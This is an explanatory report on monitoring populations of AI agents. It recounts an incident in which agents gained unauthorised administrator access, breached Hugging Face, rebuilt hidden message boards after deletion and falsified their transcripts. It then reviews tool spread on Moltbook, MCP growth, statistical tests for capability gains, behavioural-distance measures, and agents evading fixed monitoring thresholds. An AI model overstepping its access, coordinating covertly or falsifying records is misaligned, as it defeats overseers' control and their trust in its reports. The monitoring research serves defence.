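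| 5 July | An alert after the package service failed, which led staff to find that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI replaced the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began to stop the runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The replacement on 6 July erased the old message board, but agents built a new one within days. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings.

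Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. A different set of actions triggered the alert on 19 July, eight days after the first breach.

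These alerts detected side effects, such as a failed service or odd account activity, and did not measure what any agent had become able to do. OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues did not test it.

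### Reconstructing who found what

To trace a find from one agent to the next, the investigators needed both the messages and the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. They started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. Wijk and colleagues reported this in their draft, and OpenAI then provided a much fuller set. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The investigators discovered only then that agents had falsified some of the records.

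Nobody could read this much text in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, using model access worth about $400,000. These analysis agents made errors that the investigators sometimes did not notice for a while. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its behaviour seem more innocent or its coordination more impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

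To check how complete the final set of transcripts was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They found the exact action that sent the message in 93 cases and a likely sender in 6 more. Most transcripts lacked some activity, partly because test environments had restarted and erased it, and the agents had also exchanged some messages elsewhere. The set is complete enough to support the overall account, but the account could credit a discovery to one agent when another had made it earlier, in activity that is missing.

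The order of events is also uncertain because the transcripts did not record when each action took place. The investigators estimated the times from clues such as dates in command output. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The estimates are good enough to show hundreds of agents changing direction over a morning, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents found something first, especially near the beginning or end of a transcript.

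Some of the records were also false. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain actions that an agent had disguised. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. Agents could also have altered the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after they had gained extensive access to the system that stored it. The investigators think significant changes are unlikely.

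### What lay outside the investigation

Wijk and colleagues did not examine how training produced the agents' behaviour, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. The only account of the training comes from OpenAI, which reports that it trained its models to cooperate through an official communication tool, and that some of them learned in rare cases to improvise other channels when the tool was off. Because this sometimes helped them earn reward, training reinforced it. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common.

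If this is right, the tendency of the main model's copies to look for one another was already in their weights before the test began. The message board then gave them new information. When OpenAI deleted the board on 6 July, it removed that information but not the tendency, so it is not surprising that a new board appeared so soon.

The investigation also did not cover events after 13 July. Six days later, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to the package service, according to OpenAI.

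## How tools, and talk of them, spread among deployed agents

The investigators of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, so they could follow a discovery from one agent to the next. Researchers who study agents run by the public can read what the agents post and count the tools that developers publish for them, but they rarely see what an agent does with a tool.

### Mentions of tools on Moltbook

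Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents only, which opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in thousands of communities. Each agent follows instructions from its owner that nobody else can see. For *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents in 4,257 communities from the site's first 12 days, about half of everything posted there.

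They searched the posts for keywords that refer to 47 "capabilities", meaning tools and techniques that an agent might talk about, whether or not it has shown it can use them. Posts by 18,350 agents mentioned at least one. The table gives the three categories. Its shares for benign and risky capabilities are calculated back from the published reproduction numbers, which measure spread.

| Category | Number | Examples | Share of the 18,350 agents | Share of all agents | Reproduction number |
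|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 29 | GitHub, Python | 57% | 22% | 2.33 |
| Dual-use | 11 | trading, automation | 71.7% | 28% | 3.53 |
| Risky | 7 | prompt injection, exploits | 21% | 8% | 1.26 |

The 71.7% is the share of agents that mentioned dual-use tools among those that mentioned at least one of the 47 capabilities. It leaves out the 28,522 agents that mentioned none, so it does not show that most agents on Moltbook talked about dual-use tools. An agent counted if it mentioned such a tool once in 12 days, even to warn others against it.

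Mentions doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours. That pace can't have lasted, since 12 days of it would have multiplied them several million times. The site was also growing very fast. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, so mentions of almost anything would have risen. The share of posts that mention a tool would better show whether interest in it was growing.

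### The epidemic model

Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the spread with the susceptible-infected-susceptible model, which epidemiologists use for diseases that people can catch repeatedly. A community is active while its agents discuss a capability and susceptible when they do not. If $I$ is the share of communities that are active, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = bI(1-I) - gI.$$

Active communities pass the topic on at rate $b$, but only susceptible ones can pick it up, so the equation includes the factor $1-I$. Discussions end at rate $g$. When few communities are active, each one activates $b/g$ others before its own discussion ends. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, $R_0$. The topic persists if $R_0$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

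Suppose $b = 0.3$ and $g = 0.1$ per day. A discussion then lasts ten days on average and starts three others, so $R_0 = 3$. The active share stops growing when new discussions balance those that end, which happens at

$$I^* = 1-\frac{g}{b} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

With 300 communities, 200 are active at that point. Each day 20 of them stop and $0.3 \times 200 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 20$ others start.

The speed of early growth depends on $b-g$, not on $b/g$. In the example, the active share at first doubles about every 3.5 days. It would double just as fast with $b = 1.2$ and $g = 1.0$, but $R_0$ would be only 1.2 and the active share would settle at 17%. Doubling times alone therefore can't show how widely a topic will persist.

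To estimate $R_0$, Zerhoudi and colleagues turned the steady-state formula around:

$$R_0 = \frac{1}{1-f}.$$

This is correct if $f$ is the share of communities active at one time, once that share has settled. But their $f$ is the share of agents that had mentioned a capability at any point by the end of the 12 days. The 3.53 for dual-use tools is $1/(1-0.717)$, so it gives no information beyond the 71.7%. If $f$ is the share of all agents, the same formula gives 1.39. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that any mentions will produce a value above 1.

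The formula can produce a high value even when nothing spreads. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance per day of mentioning a dual-use tool for the first time, regardless of what other agents write. After 12 days, $1-0.9^{12}$, or about 72%, will have mentioned one, and the formula gives an $R_0$ of about 3.5. After 24 days it gives 12.5, although the agents' behaviour has not changed.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also conclude that the spread "resists suppression". By their stated method, cutting transmission by 70% should lower $R_0$ by 70%, to 0.70 for benign capabilities and 0.38 for risky ones, and both topics would die out. Yet they report 1.09 and 1.03, even though discussions also end sooner in their scenario. Their figures match a different calculation, which reduces $f$ by 85% and puts the result back into $1/(1-f)$. This formula can't give a value below 1, however strong the intervention,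 so their conclusion does not follow.

### Why many agents mention the same tool

Agents may mention a tool because they read about it in another agent's post, because a company has just released it, or because their owners told them to. They may also mention the same tool because they run on similar models with similar instructions.

Zerhoudi and colleagues checked whether the timing of mentions looked like contagion by shuffling the timestamps 1,000 times while keeping the record of which agent posted in which community. The real timing differed from the shuffled versions for benign and dual-use capabilities but not for risky ones (p = 0.993). However, a product release would also cluster mentions in time, so the test cannot distinguish contagion from a common cause, as they acknowledge. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early study of the Moltbook network, cites a more general result that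 observational data usually cannot separate contagion from the tendency of similar members to form links.

The following data would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Agents pick it up from one another | The site shows a post about the tool to a random half of agents, and that half mentions it more |
| An outside event | Mentions jump after a release, even among agents whose reading logs contain no post about it |
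| Owners' orders | Dated instructions name the tool before the agent does |
| Similar models and instructions | Copies of the agents mention the tool just as often when they run alone |

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, tried to relate adoption to exposure in a Moltbook archive covering 90,704 agents. They counted any phrase of two to five words used by at least two agents as a cascade, and found 10,323 cascades, of which 317 concerned skills. In one of their statistical models, adoption becomes more likely with each exposure up to about the 22nd. In another, every additional exposure lowers the rate of adoption by 47%. Yee and Koh interpret both results as saturation, but the results conflict on whether early exposures make adoption more or less likely. Shared wording is also a crude measure, because agents may use the same two words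 independently, and it misses agents that adopt a tool without quoting the post.

Humans may well be directing what agents post on Moltbook. Li recounts that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. One owner could therefore make dozens of agents mention a tool by changing their instructions. People could also use a security flaw to post directly as an agent.

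Li tried to detect human involvement from posting times. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li takes a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a ratio above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5 and 54.8% had a ratio above 1.

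These percentages are uncertain because Moltbook shut down for 44 hours during the period. An agent that posted 41 times, every four hours except for one 44-hour gap, would have a ratio of 1.25 and look human-influenced. Unless Li removed that gap, the method could misclassify many regular agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues go further and argue that no outsider can tell from a single post whether an owner ordered it, because private instructions could produce any post an agent might write by itself. The main exception is a post that reacts to news too quickly for a person to have arranged it.

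The shutdown could also provide a partial test of contagion. For 44 hours, agents could not read one another's posts on Moltbook, but news could still reach their owners. If the same agents mentioned a tool much more often after the shutdown than before it, something outside the site probably caused the increase.

### The growth of published tools

Agents often get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to other software. A developer publishes a server, a small program that offers one or more tools. The agent's harness gets a list of tools from the server and passes their names and descriptions to the model, which chooses a tool and writes the inputs for the call.

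In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined 177,436 of these tools on 19,388 public servers to measure agents' action space, the set of actions open to them. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. The model also labelled each server as narrow if it connects to one service, or general-purpose if it gives access to something as open as a web browser. Human validators agreed with 81% of the model's tool labels and 72% of its server labels.

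The starting figures below are from November 2024 or January 2025, and the later ones are from February 2026.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools | 4,888 | 177,436 |
| Monthly downloads of servers | 0.08 million | 14 million |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% | 65% |
| General-purpose tools' share of downloads | 41% | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 | 1,578 |
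| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% | 62% |

The shift towards action tools is mainly in what people install. Downloads moved towards a few kinds of tool that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, and the general-purpose share of published servers stayed near 21% throughout.

A published tool may have no users, so Stein used downloads to approximate use. Download counts were available for only 3,854 of the servers, about one in five, and they record installations rather than calls. An agent that starts on a new virtual machine every day may download the same server each time, while an agent that connects to a server over the internet downloads nothing. Stein suggests that the counts may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

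The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has eight tools that edit a calendar and two that read it, the method attributes 80% of the use to action tools, even if users only read their calendars. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore good evidence that more of the installed software allows agents to act, but weaker evidence that agents act more often.

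Counting tools also overstates how many different things agents can do. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code of public servers and could assign 953,172 of them to 58,915 functions, or about 16 tools per function. Sending an email through Gmail, for instance, had 18 tools. Tang and colleagues class 15% of the tools as software development, compared with 67% in Stein's study. However, they put areas such as infrastructure, data and the web in separate categories, so the difference does not show that developers turned to other fields between the two studies.

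### From a tool's existence to reliable use

A tool makes an agent more capable only if it exists, the agent knows of it and has access to it, the agent actually uses it, and using it reliably helps. Each dataset covers a different part of this chain:

| Stage | Evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Published tools (Stein; Tang and colleagues) | Nobody may install the tool |
| Awareness | Mentions (Zerhoudi and colleagues; Yee and Koh) | The agent may have no access to it |
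| Access | Downloads (Stein) | The agent may never call it |
| Use | Records of calls | The call may fail or not help |
| Reliable success | Repeated tests with and without the tool | The test tasks may not resemble real ones |

Zerhoudi and colleagues measured only awareness, and they state that they cannot tell from their data whether an agent that mentions a capability can use it. They also claim that the rate of exposure sets an upper limit on how fast capabilities can spread. This holds only if exposure includes private channels, which their data do not cover. For example, an owner can install a tool directly, and the agent then learns of it from the server's list. A software update could also give every agent a tool overnight without any post on Moltbook.

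Agents have less reliable access to tools than directories make it appear. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 MCP projects as abandoned or of little value. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 working servers were unreachable when checked again about three days later.

The chain is similar for skills, which are files of written instructions that tell an agent how to carry out a task. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw. It grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in 91 days, and the most popular 10% received 47% of the downloads. They distinguish between what a skill's text describes, what the computer's settings allow and what the agent does. These can differ, so the same skill can give two agents different powers. Download counts miss some of the spread.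 According to *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026), people reuse skills largely by copying and editing the files, which registries do not track.

Agents often use other methods even when they have been given a tool. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compared ways of giving coding agents their tools, the agent relied exclusively on its MCP tools in only 6 of 21 runs. Tang and colleagues found that grouping the same tools by function, instead of presenting them in one long list, raised the share of tasks completed by up to 12 percentage points.

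Frequent use is not the same as success either. *SkillsBench* (2026) gave agents skills written for particular tasks and recorded whether they opened them:

| Model and harness | Used the skill | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 99.2% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 74.3% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 68.2% | 61.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 in OpenHands | 57.9% | 54.0% |

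Claude Opus 4.7 used the skills less often in Claude Code than in OpenHands but solved more tasks in Claude Code. *Skill Following* (2026) likewise found that agents that often search for and retrieve skills do not necessarily get better results.

The table does not show how much the skills helped, because an agent might have solved many of the tasks without them. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) measures the benefit as the pass rate with the skill minus the pass rate without it, for the same model, harness and tasks, with three runs per task. If Kimi K2.6 solved 50% of the tasks without skills, the skills would have added 4 points. With 261 trials in each condition, about the number in each row of the table, the standard error of that difference would be more than 4 points, so a gain of this size could easily be due to chance.

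## Monitoring a whole population of agents

Counts of tools, or of posts that mention them, do not show what any particular agent can do. A company that runs its own agents can check this directly by giving them all a capability test at regular intervals and looking for higher success rates. Testing a large population takes many tasks, and some agents will regularly appear to improve by chance alone.

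### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose an agent used to solve 50% of tasks and now solves 60%. A test with 80% power would detect this gain four times out of five. If the test works at the 5% level, it also raises an alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of tasks that each version of the agent must take is roughly

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

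The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the formula gives $7.84 \times 0.49/0.01 \approx 384$, and a more exact formula gives 388, so each version of the agent needs about 390 tasks. The same number applies when comparing an agent with a peer. Detecting a smaller gain takes many more tasks, about 1,560 per version for a rise from 50% to 55%.

Giving both versions the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose only the new version succeeds on 15% of the tasks, only the old one succeeds on 5%, and both have the same result on the remaining 80%. The difference is still 10 points, but about 150 tasks are enough to detect it, because the tasks with the same result add almost no noise.

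### False alarms among 1,200 agents

About 1,200 agents used the message board at OpenAI. Testing that many on 390 tasks each takes 468,000 attempts per round. If no agent has changed, a 5% false-alarm rate will still produce about 60 alarms, about half of them for apparent gains. If one agent has really gained 10 points, any given alarm has only about a 1.3% chance of being the real one. Agents that lead only by chance are therefore a bigger problem here than in a group of twenty.

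The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. An agent then triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below about 0.00004, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole round to at most 5%. But with 390 tasks, the chance of detecting a real 10-point gain falls from 80% to about 10%. Restoring it to 80% requires about 1,200 tasks per version.

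The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share. The tester ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share of false alarms. The $k$ agents with the smallest p-values then count as changed. With 1,200 agents and $q = 10\%$, a single changed agent needs a p-value below about 0.00008, which is hardly easier than under Bonferroni. If 100 agents have changed, the limit for the hundredth is about 0.008. The procedure therefore works much better for a tool that has spread through the population than for one agent that has pulled ahead.

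For a lone leader, a retest on new tasks is often the better choice, as it was with the twenty identical agents. Saved copies of the 60 flagged agents' earlier versions should take the same new tasks, because an agent may have been flagged only because its old score was low by chance. If none of the 60 has changed, about three will show a significant difference again, and only half of those in the same direction as before. With 390 tasks per version, the second test requires a tenth as many attempts as the first. A real 10-point gain would show up in both tests only 64% of the time, so it makes sense to use more tasks in the second.

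### Checking continuously

Operators may also want to check the results as they come in, but this raises the false-alarm rate. If they test for a difference at the 5% level after every batch of tasks and stop at the first positive result, they will get a false alarm about 14% of the time with five tests and about 25% with twenty.

Sequential tests allow for these repeated checks. In the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester keeps a running total of the evidence. To decide between success rates of 50% and 60%, each success adds $\ln(0.6/0.5) \approx 0.18$ and each failure adds $\ln(0.4/0.5) \approx -0.22$. The tester concludes that the agent has improved if the total reaches 2.77, and that it has not if the total falls to −1.56. These limits give about 5% false alarms and 80% power. On average, the test ends after about 70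 tasks if the agent is unchanged and about 100 if it has improved, while a test of fixed length would need about 150. (All three numbers are far below 390 because they treat the old success rate of 50% as known and look only for gains.)

An agent that has not improved today may still improve next month. To detect later improvements, the cumulative-sum method (CUSUM) keeps the same running total but resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a high threshold. With a threshold of 14, an unchanged agent completes at least 1.2 million tasks between false alarms on average. If 1,200 agents each do 100 tasks a day, the operator gets at most about one false alarm every ten days on average. An agent whose success rate rises to 60% triggers an alarm after about 700 tasks, which takes one week.

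### Fresh tasks

These calculations assume that the tasks stay equally difficult, which is doubtful if the operator keeps reusing them. An agent can save the solution to an old task and pass it to its peers. The whole population's score then rises, although no agent has become better at new tasks. Using 390 fresh tasks every week avoids this but requires more than 20,000 a year.

A fresh set of tasks may be easier than the last one, which would make all the agents appear to improve at once. To check, the operator can give the new tasks to frozen copies of some earlier agents. If the frozen copies also score higher than before, the new tasks are easier. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend measuring an agent against an internal baseline, because the conditions around it change too. In their example, a booking agent passes its test in a marketplace with a handful of competitors. Six months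 later, it competes with dozens of agents for the same slots, and the old result is no longer a good measure of how well it can do its job.

### Behavioural distance

Behavioural distance measures how differently two agents act in the same situations. Unlike a capability test, it requires no correct answers, so it can cover situations that nobody has written a task for.

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, defined such a measure for teams of simulated robots. In each situation, a robot's policy gives a probability distribution over possible movements. The Wasserstein distance between two policies is, roughly, the least effort it would take to reshape one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability has to move and how far. For two bell curves with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, it is

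$$W = \sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}.$$

If one policy picks speeds with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 5, the Wasserstein distance between them is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. The KL divergence, which Zhang and colleagues used to study lazy agents, is less suitable because it grows without limit as policies become less random. If two policies' means are 1 apart and both standard deviations shrink from 1 to 0.1, the Wasserstein distance stays at 1, while the KL divergence rises from 0.5 to 50.

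To find the behavioural distance $d(i,j)$ between two agents, Bettini and colleagues run the team, record every situation that any of its members encounters, and average the Wasserstein distance over all of them. They compute what each policy would do even in situations that only a teammate met. An agent therefore does not count as different just because it is in a different place. System Neural Diversity, or SND, is the mean distance over all pairs of the $n$ agents:

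$$\text{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(i,j).$$

A mean can hide an outlier. The two teams below have the same SND.

| Team | A to B | A to C | B to C | SND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outlier | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Three different agents | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first team, A and B behave identically and C is the outlier, while in the second, no agent stands out. Bettini and colleagues point out that the sum of an agent's distances to the other agents gives its contribution to the team's diversity. In the first team, the sums are 6 for A and B and 12 for C, so C accounts for half of the total. In the second, all three sums are 8.

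The problem gets worse as the population grows. If one agent is at a distance of 6 from 1,199 identical peers, SND is only 0.01. If the new behaviour then spreads, SND rises to about 3 when half the agents have adopted it and falls back to 0.01 when all but one have. An SND of 0.01 can therefore mean one innovator or one holdout. An operator looking for a leader should watch each agent's average distance from the others, which is 6 for the innovator and 0.005 for everyone else.

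Even a clear outlier may not be more capable than its peers. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained teams of five physically identical agents to play football. In some teams, one agent became a goalkeeper and stayed in its own goal wherever the ball was. Its role made it stand out clearly in the distances between pairs of agents, but those distances do not measure whether it was better at football than its teammates.

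Behavioural distance can also reveal a skill that does not show up in scores. In one of the SND experiments, two robots had to travel together at a set speed. When a headwind began, they learned that one of them could shield the other. After the wind stopped, their reward returned to its earlier level, but SND showed that their behaviour was still different, because they had kept the shielding formation. When the wind returned, they earned the maximum reward immediately.

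### Comparing fewer pairs

A population of 1,200 agents has $1{,}200 \times 1{,}199/2 = 719{,}400$ pairs. *Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) replaces the average over all of them with an average over a selection. This gives a graph in which each agent is a point and each selected pair is a line between two points.

In the simplest version, the computer includes each pair with a probability of 10%, which would leave about 71,940 of the 719,400. In a training run with 100 agents, the sampled average closely followed the full SND at every check and took about a tenth of the time. With 500 agents, one measurement took 1.6 seconds instead of 15.5. If $D$ is the largest possible distance and the sample contains $m$ pairs, the error is, with 95% confidence, at most

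$$D\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}}.$$

For 71,940 pairs, the bound is about 0.5% of $D$. It depends on the number of sampled pairs, not the population size, so a larger population does not need a larger sample for the same precision.

This is accurate enough to estimate the average, but not to notice the single innovator, because with distances of up to 6 the error could be 0.03, and the innovator changes SND by only 0.01. The innovator would still be easy to find from its distances to other agents, since a 10% sample compares it with about 120 peers. A much smaller sample would miss some agents entirely. For example, a sample of 0.1% of the pairs would leave out about 30% of the 1,200 agents.

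Another version avoids this by comparing every agent with the same number of randomly chosen partners. With 500 agents and nine partners each, Ray used only 2,250 of the 124,750 pairs, and the results were within 0.13% of the full SND. For 1,200 agents with eleven partners each, this would take 6,600 comparisons, less than 1% of all pairs. Ray tested how well the method estimates the average, so an operator looking for outliers would want to check separately whether eleven comparisons per agent are enough when behaviour varies a lot.

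Choosing pairs by some other rule can give a misleading result. For example, if the population has split into two groups that behave differently and rarely communicate, comparing only agents that communicate with each other will mostly pair agents from the same group, so the measured diversity will be low. Ray treats this as a legitimate measure of local diversity, but it is the wrong measure for detecting that a group has diverged from the rest.

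### Agents known only by their replies

SND requires access to each policy's probabilities, but someone who monitors other companies' agents can usually see only what the agents write. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2026) presents a method for this case, the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS).

The monitor asks every agent the same set of questions on each date, several times each because replies vary. A separate model converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Averaging an agent's vectors for each question gives a profile of the agent on that date. The monitor then computes the distance $D_{ij}$ between every two profiles, including profiles from different dates, and looks for points $z_i$ in a space of a few dimensions that reproduce these distances as closely as possible:

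$$\min_{z}\ \sum_{i,j}\big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert - D_{ij}\big)^2.$$

The result is a map on which every agent has one point for each date. All dates need to share one map because separate maps, each made from the distances between agents on one date, would look the same after a change that moved all the agents in the same direction. The shared map shows such a change because it also uses the distances between dates.

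To test whether an agent has changed, the monitor measures how far the agent's point has moved between two dates. It then pools the agent's replies from both dates, repeatedly splits them at random into two sets, and measures the distance between the sets each time. If the agent has not changed, the date of a reply should not matter, so the real distance should be similar to the shuffled distances. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the real one.

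In simulations, this test detected changes almost as well as an ideal test built with knowledge of how the data had been generated. But it raised false alarms in 5% to 10% of unchanged agents when the target was 5%, which would be 60 to 120 among 1,200 unchanged agents. A variant that uses separate replies to build the map and to measure the movement brings the rate close to 5%, but loses some power. Correcting for many agents also takes a lot of computation. A Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/1,200 is 1 in 24,000, so each agent would need about 24,000 shuffles before its p-value could be small enough.

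The group test checks whether the whole cloud of points has moved. It measures the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between points from different dates, minus the average distance between points within each date. The computer then randomly swaps each agent's two dates with a probability of one half, recalculates the energy distance, and repeats this many times. The test needs much less computation because the map stays the same, and its false-alarm rate in simulations was close to 5%. It can detect a small shift that many agents share, such as the spread of a new tool, but one agent that moves a long way will barely affect a large cloud.

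### An experiment with digital members of Congress

Bridgeford and Helm tried the method on 99 agents that each played a member of the United States Congress. All the agents used the same small language model, and each had a database of its politician's Twitter posts. Before answering a question, an agent retrieved the two most relevant posts up to a given date. The researchers asked 300 questions at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024 and collected 25 replies to each. The questions were split evenly among public health, general politics, and sweets and chocolate.

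The researchers expected COVID-19 to change the answers about health more than the others. They used the questions about sweets to check for general drift in how politicians write. For health, the four largest shifts all came in the first two years of the pandemic. The researchers also ranked the 13 intervals between dates by average shift and compared the ranking with how close each interval was to April 2021, the middle of that two-year period.

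| Questions | Rank correlation with closeness to April 2021 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sweets and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 |

The pattern fits the prediction, but with only 13 intervals, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.21, so the results for health and politics are not clearly different. The agents' answers also changed somewhat on all three topics, even sweets. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the method can detect a real event, but it covers only one event and one type of agent.

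It is also a clear case of changed behaviour without any sign of greater capability. The model stayed the same throughout, and only the posts in the databases changed. Bridgeford and Helm note that the method cannot show whether a shift comes from an agent's model, database, tools or surroundings. They knew the cause here because they had built the agents themselves.

The choice of questions matters just as much, because someone who had asked only about sweets would have missed the effect of the pandemic. There is no established way to tell whether a set of questions is broad enough. The method also treats each reply as independent of the others. An agent with a memory changes a little with every conversation, so the monitor would first have to learn how much change is normal for it.

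### From a change in behaviour to a capability test

An agent's behaviour can change without a gain in capability, because it has new information, a different role or a new way of phrasing its answers. A gain in capability, meanwhile, may barely show in the replies. In the earlier example of counting the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE", the right reply (1,260) and the wrong one (2,520) differ only in the number given. Their vectors could be almost identical, while a polite rewording of the same answer could move the vector further. Averaging the replies can also hide a gain, because an agent that occasionally finds a brilliant solution may have nearly the same average as before.

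A change in behaviour is still useful for deciding which agents to test. Suppose 12 of 1,200 agents have gained a capability, and a behavioural test flags 60% of them and 8% of the others. It will flag about 102 agents, of which about 7 have the capability. A random selection of 102 agents would contain about one on average. The operator can then give the flagged agents a long capability test that would be too expensive for the whole population. Testing only the flagged agents would miss about 5 of the 12, so it also makes sense to test some unflagged agents.

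For each flagged agent, the operator can run the current version and a saved earlier version on the same fresh tasks. If the current version does better, the operator can look for the source of the improvement by removing the agent's new notes and tools or by randomly swapping agents between positions.

### Sudden jumps and tightly connected groups

Testing agents one at a time can miss what they can do together. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent finds the news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them by running code, and a fourth hands out the work and writes the summary. The group can produce the report though no member could do so alone. The researchers argue that general intelligence could first appear in such a network, without a clear moment of arrival, and that it might go unrecognised at first.

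They propose watching for sudden jumps in the problems that a collective can solve, especially if its members are also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely. A jump could occur without any change in the individual agents, for example if someone introduces a better orchestrator. Because the change could also be gradual, they suggest tracking three things over time:

- the most complex tasks that the best groups can complete
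- how often new collaborations produce new capabilities
- whether stable groups with heavy internal communication are forming

A jump in what a group can solve needs the same checks as a jump in one agent's score. A group that has grown may solve more tasks only because it makes more attempts, so it should be compared with a single agent that has the same total budget.

To find tightly connected groups, a monitor can draw an interaction graph, in which a line joins any two agents that exchange messages or tasks. If 1% of the pairs in a population of 1,200 agents are connected, a random group of 20 will have about two connected pairs out of 190. A group with 171 connected pairs would stand out. Smaller differences are harder to judge, because there are about $10^{43}$ possible groups of 20 and a search will always find some that are denser than average. The monitor can set its threshold by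 running the same search on random rearrangements of the graph.

Tomašev and colleagues call a tightly connected group of agents a possible "intelligence core", but heavy communication is weak evidence of intelligence. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents exchanged messages for days about a scorer that did not exist. Such a group is therefore another candidate for testing. Once a group has passed a test that its members fail alone, contribution measures such as the Shapley value can help show which members the result depends on.

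The graph also includes only the interactions that were recorded. The agents at OpenAI left messages on a service for software packages, so a graph built from the official communication tool would have shown no connections between them. Tomašev and colleagues add that existing methods, developed for human social networks, do not fit agents well, because an agent may disappear and start again, make copies of itself or act through others. They also expect agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, for instance by spreading out their transactions. They propose varying the measures and keeping the exact triggers secret, as financial auditors do.

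### Networks without an operator

Tomašev and colleagues designed their proposal for a controlled market in which every agent has a registered identity and a central system records its transactions. Reid and colleagues point out that open networks have neither. When several organisations' agents meet on one platform, the platform's operator can see who deals with whom. On the open internet, no one can see the whole graph, and no organisation is responsible for watching it.

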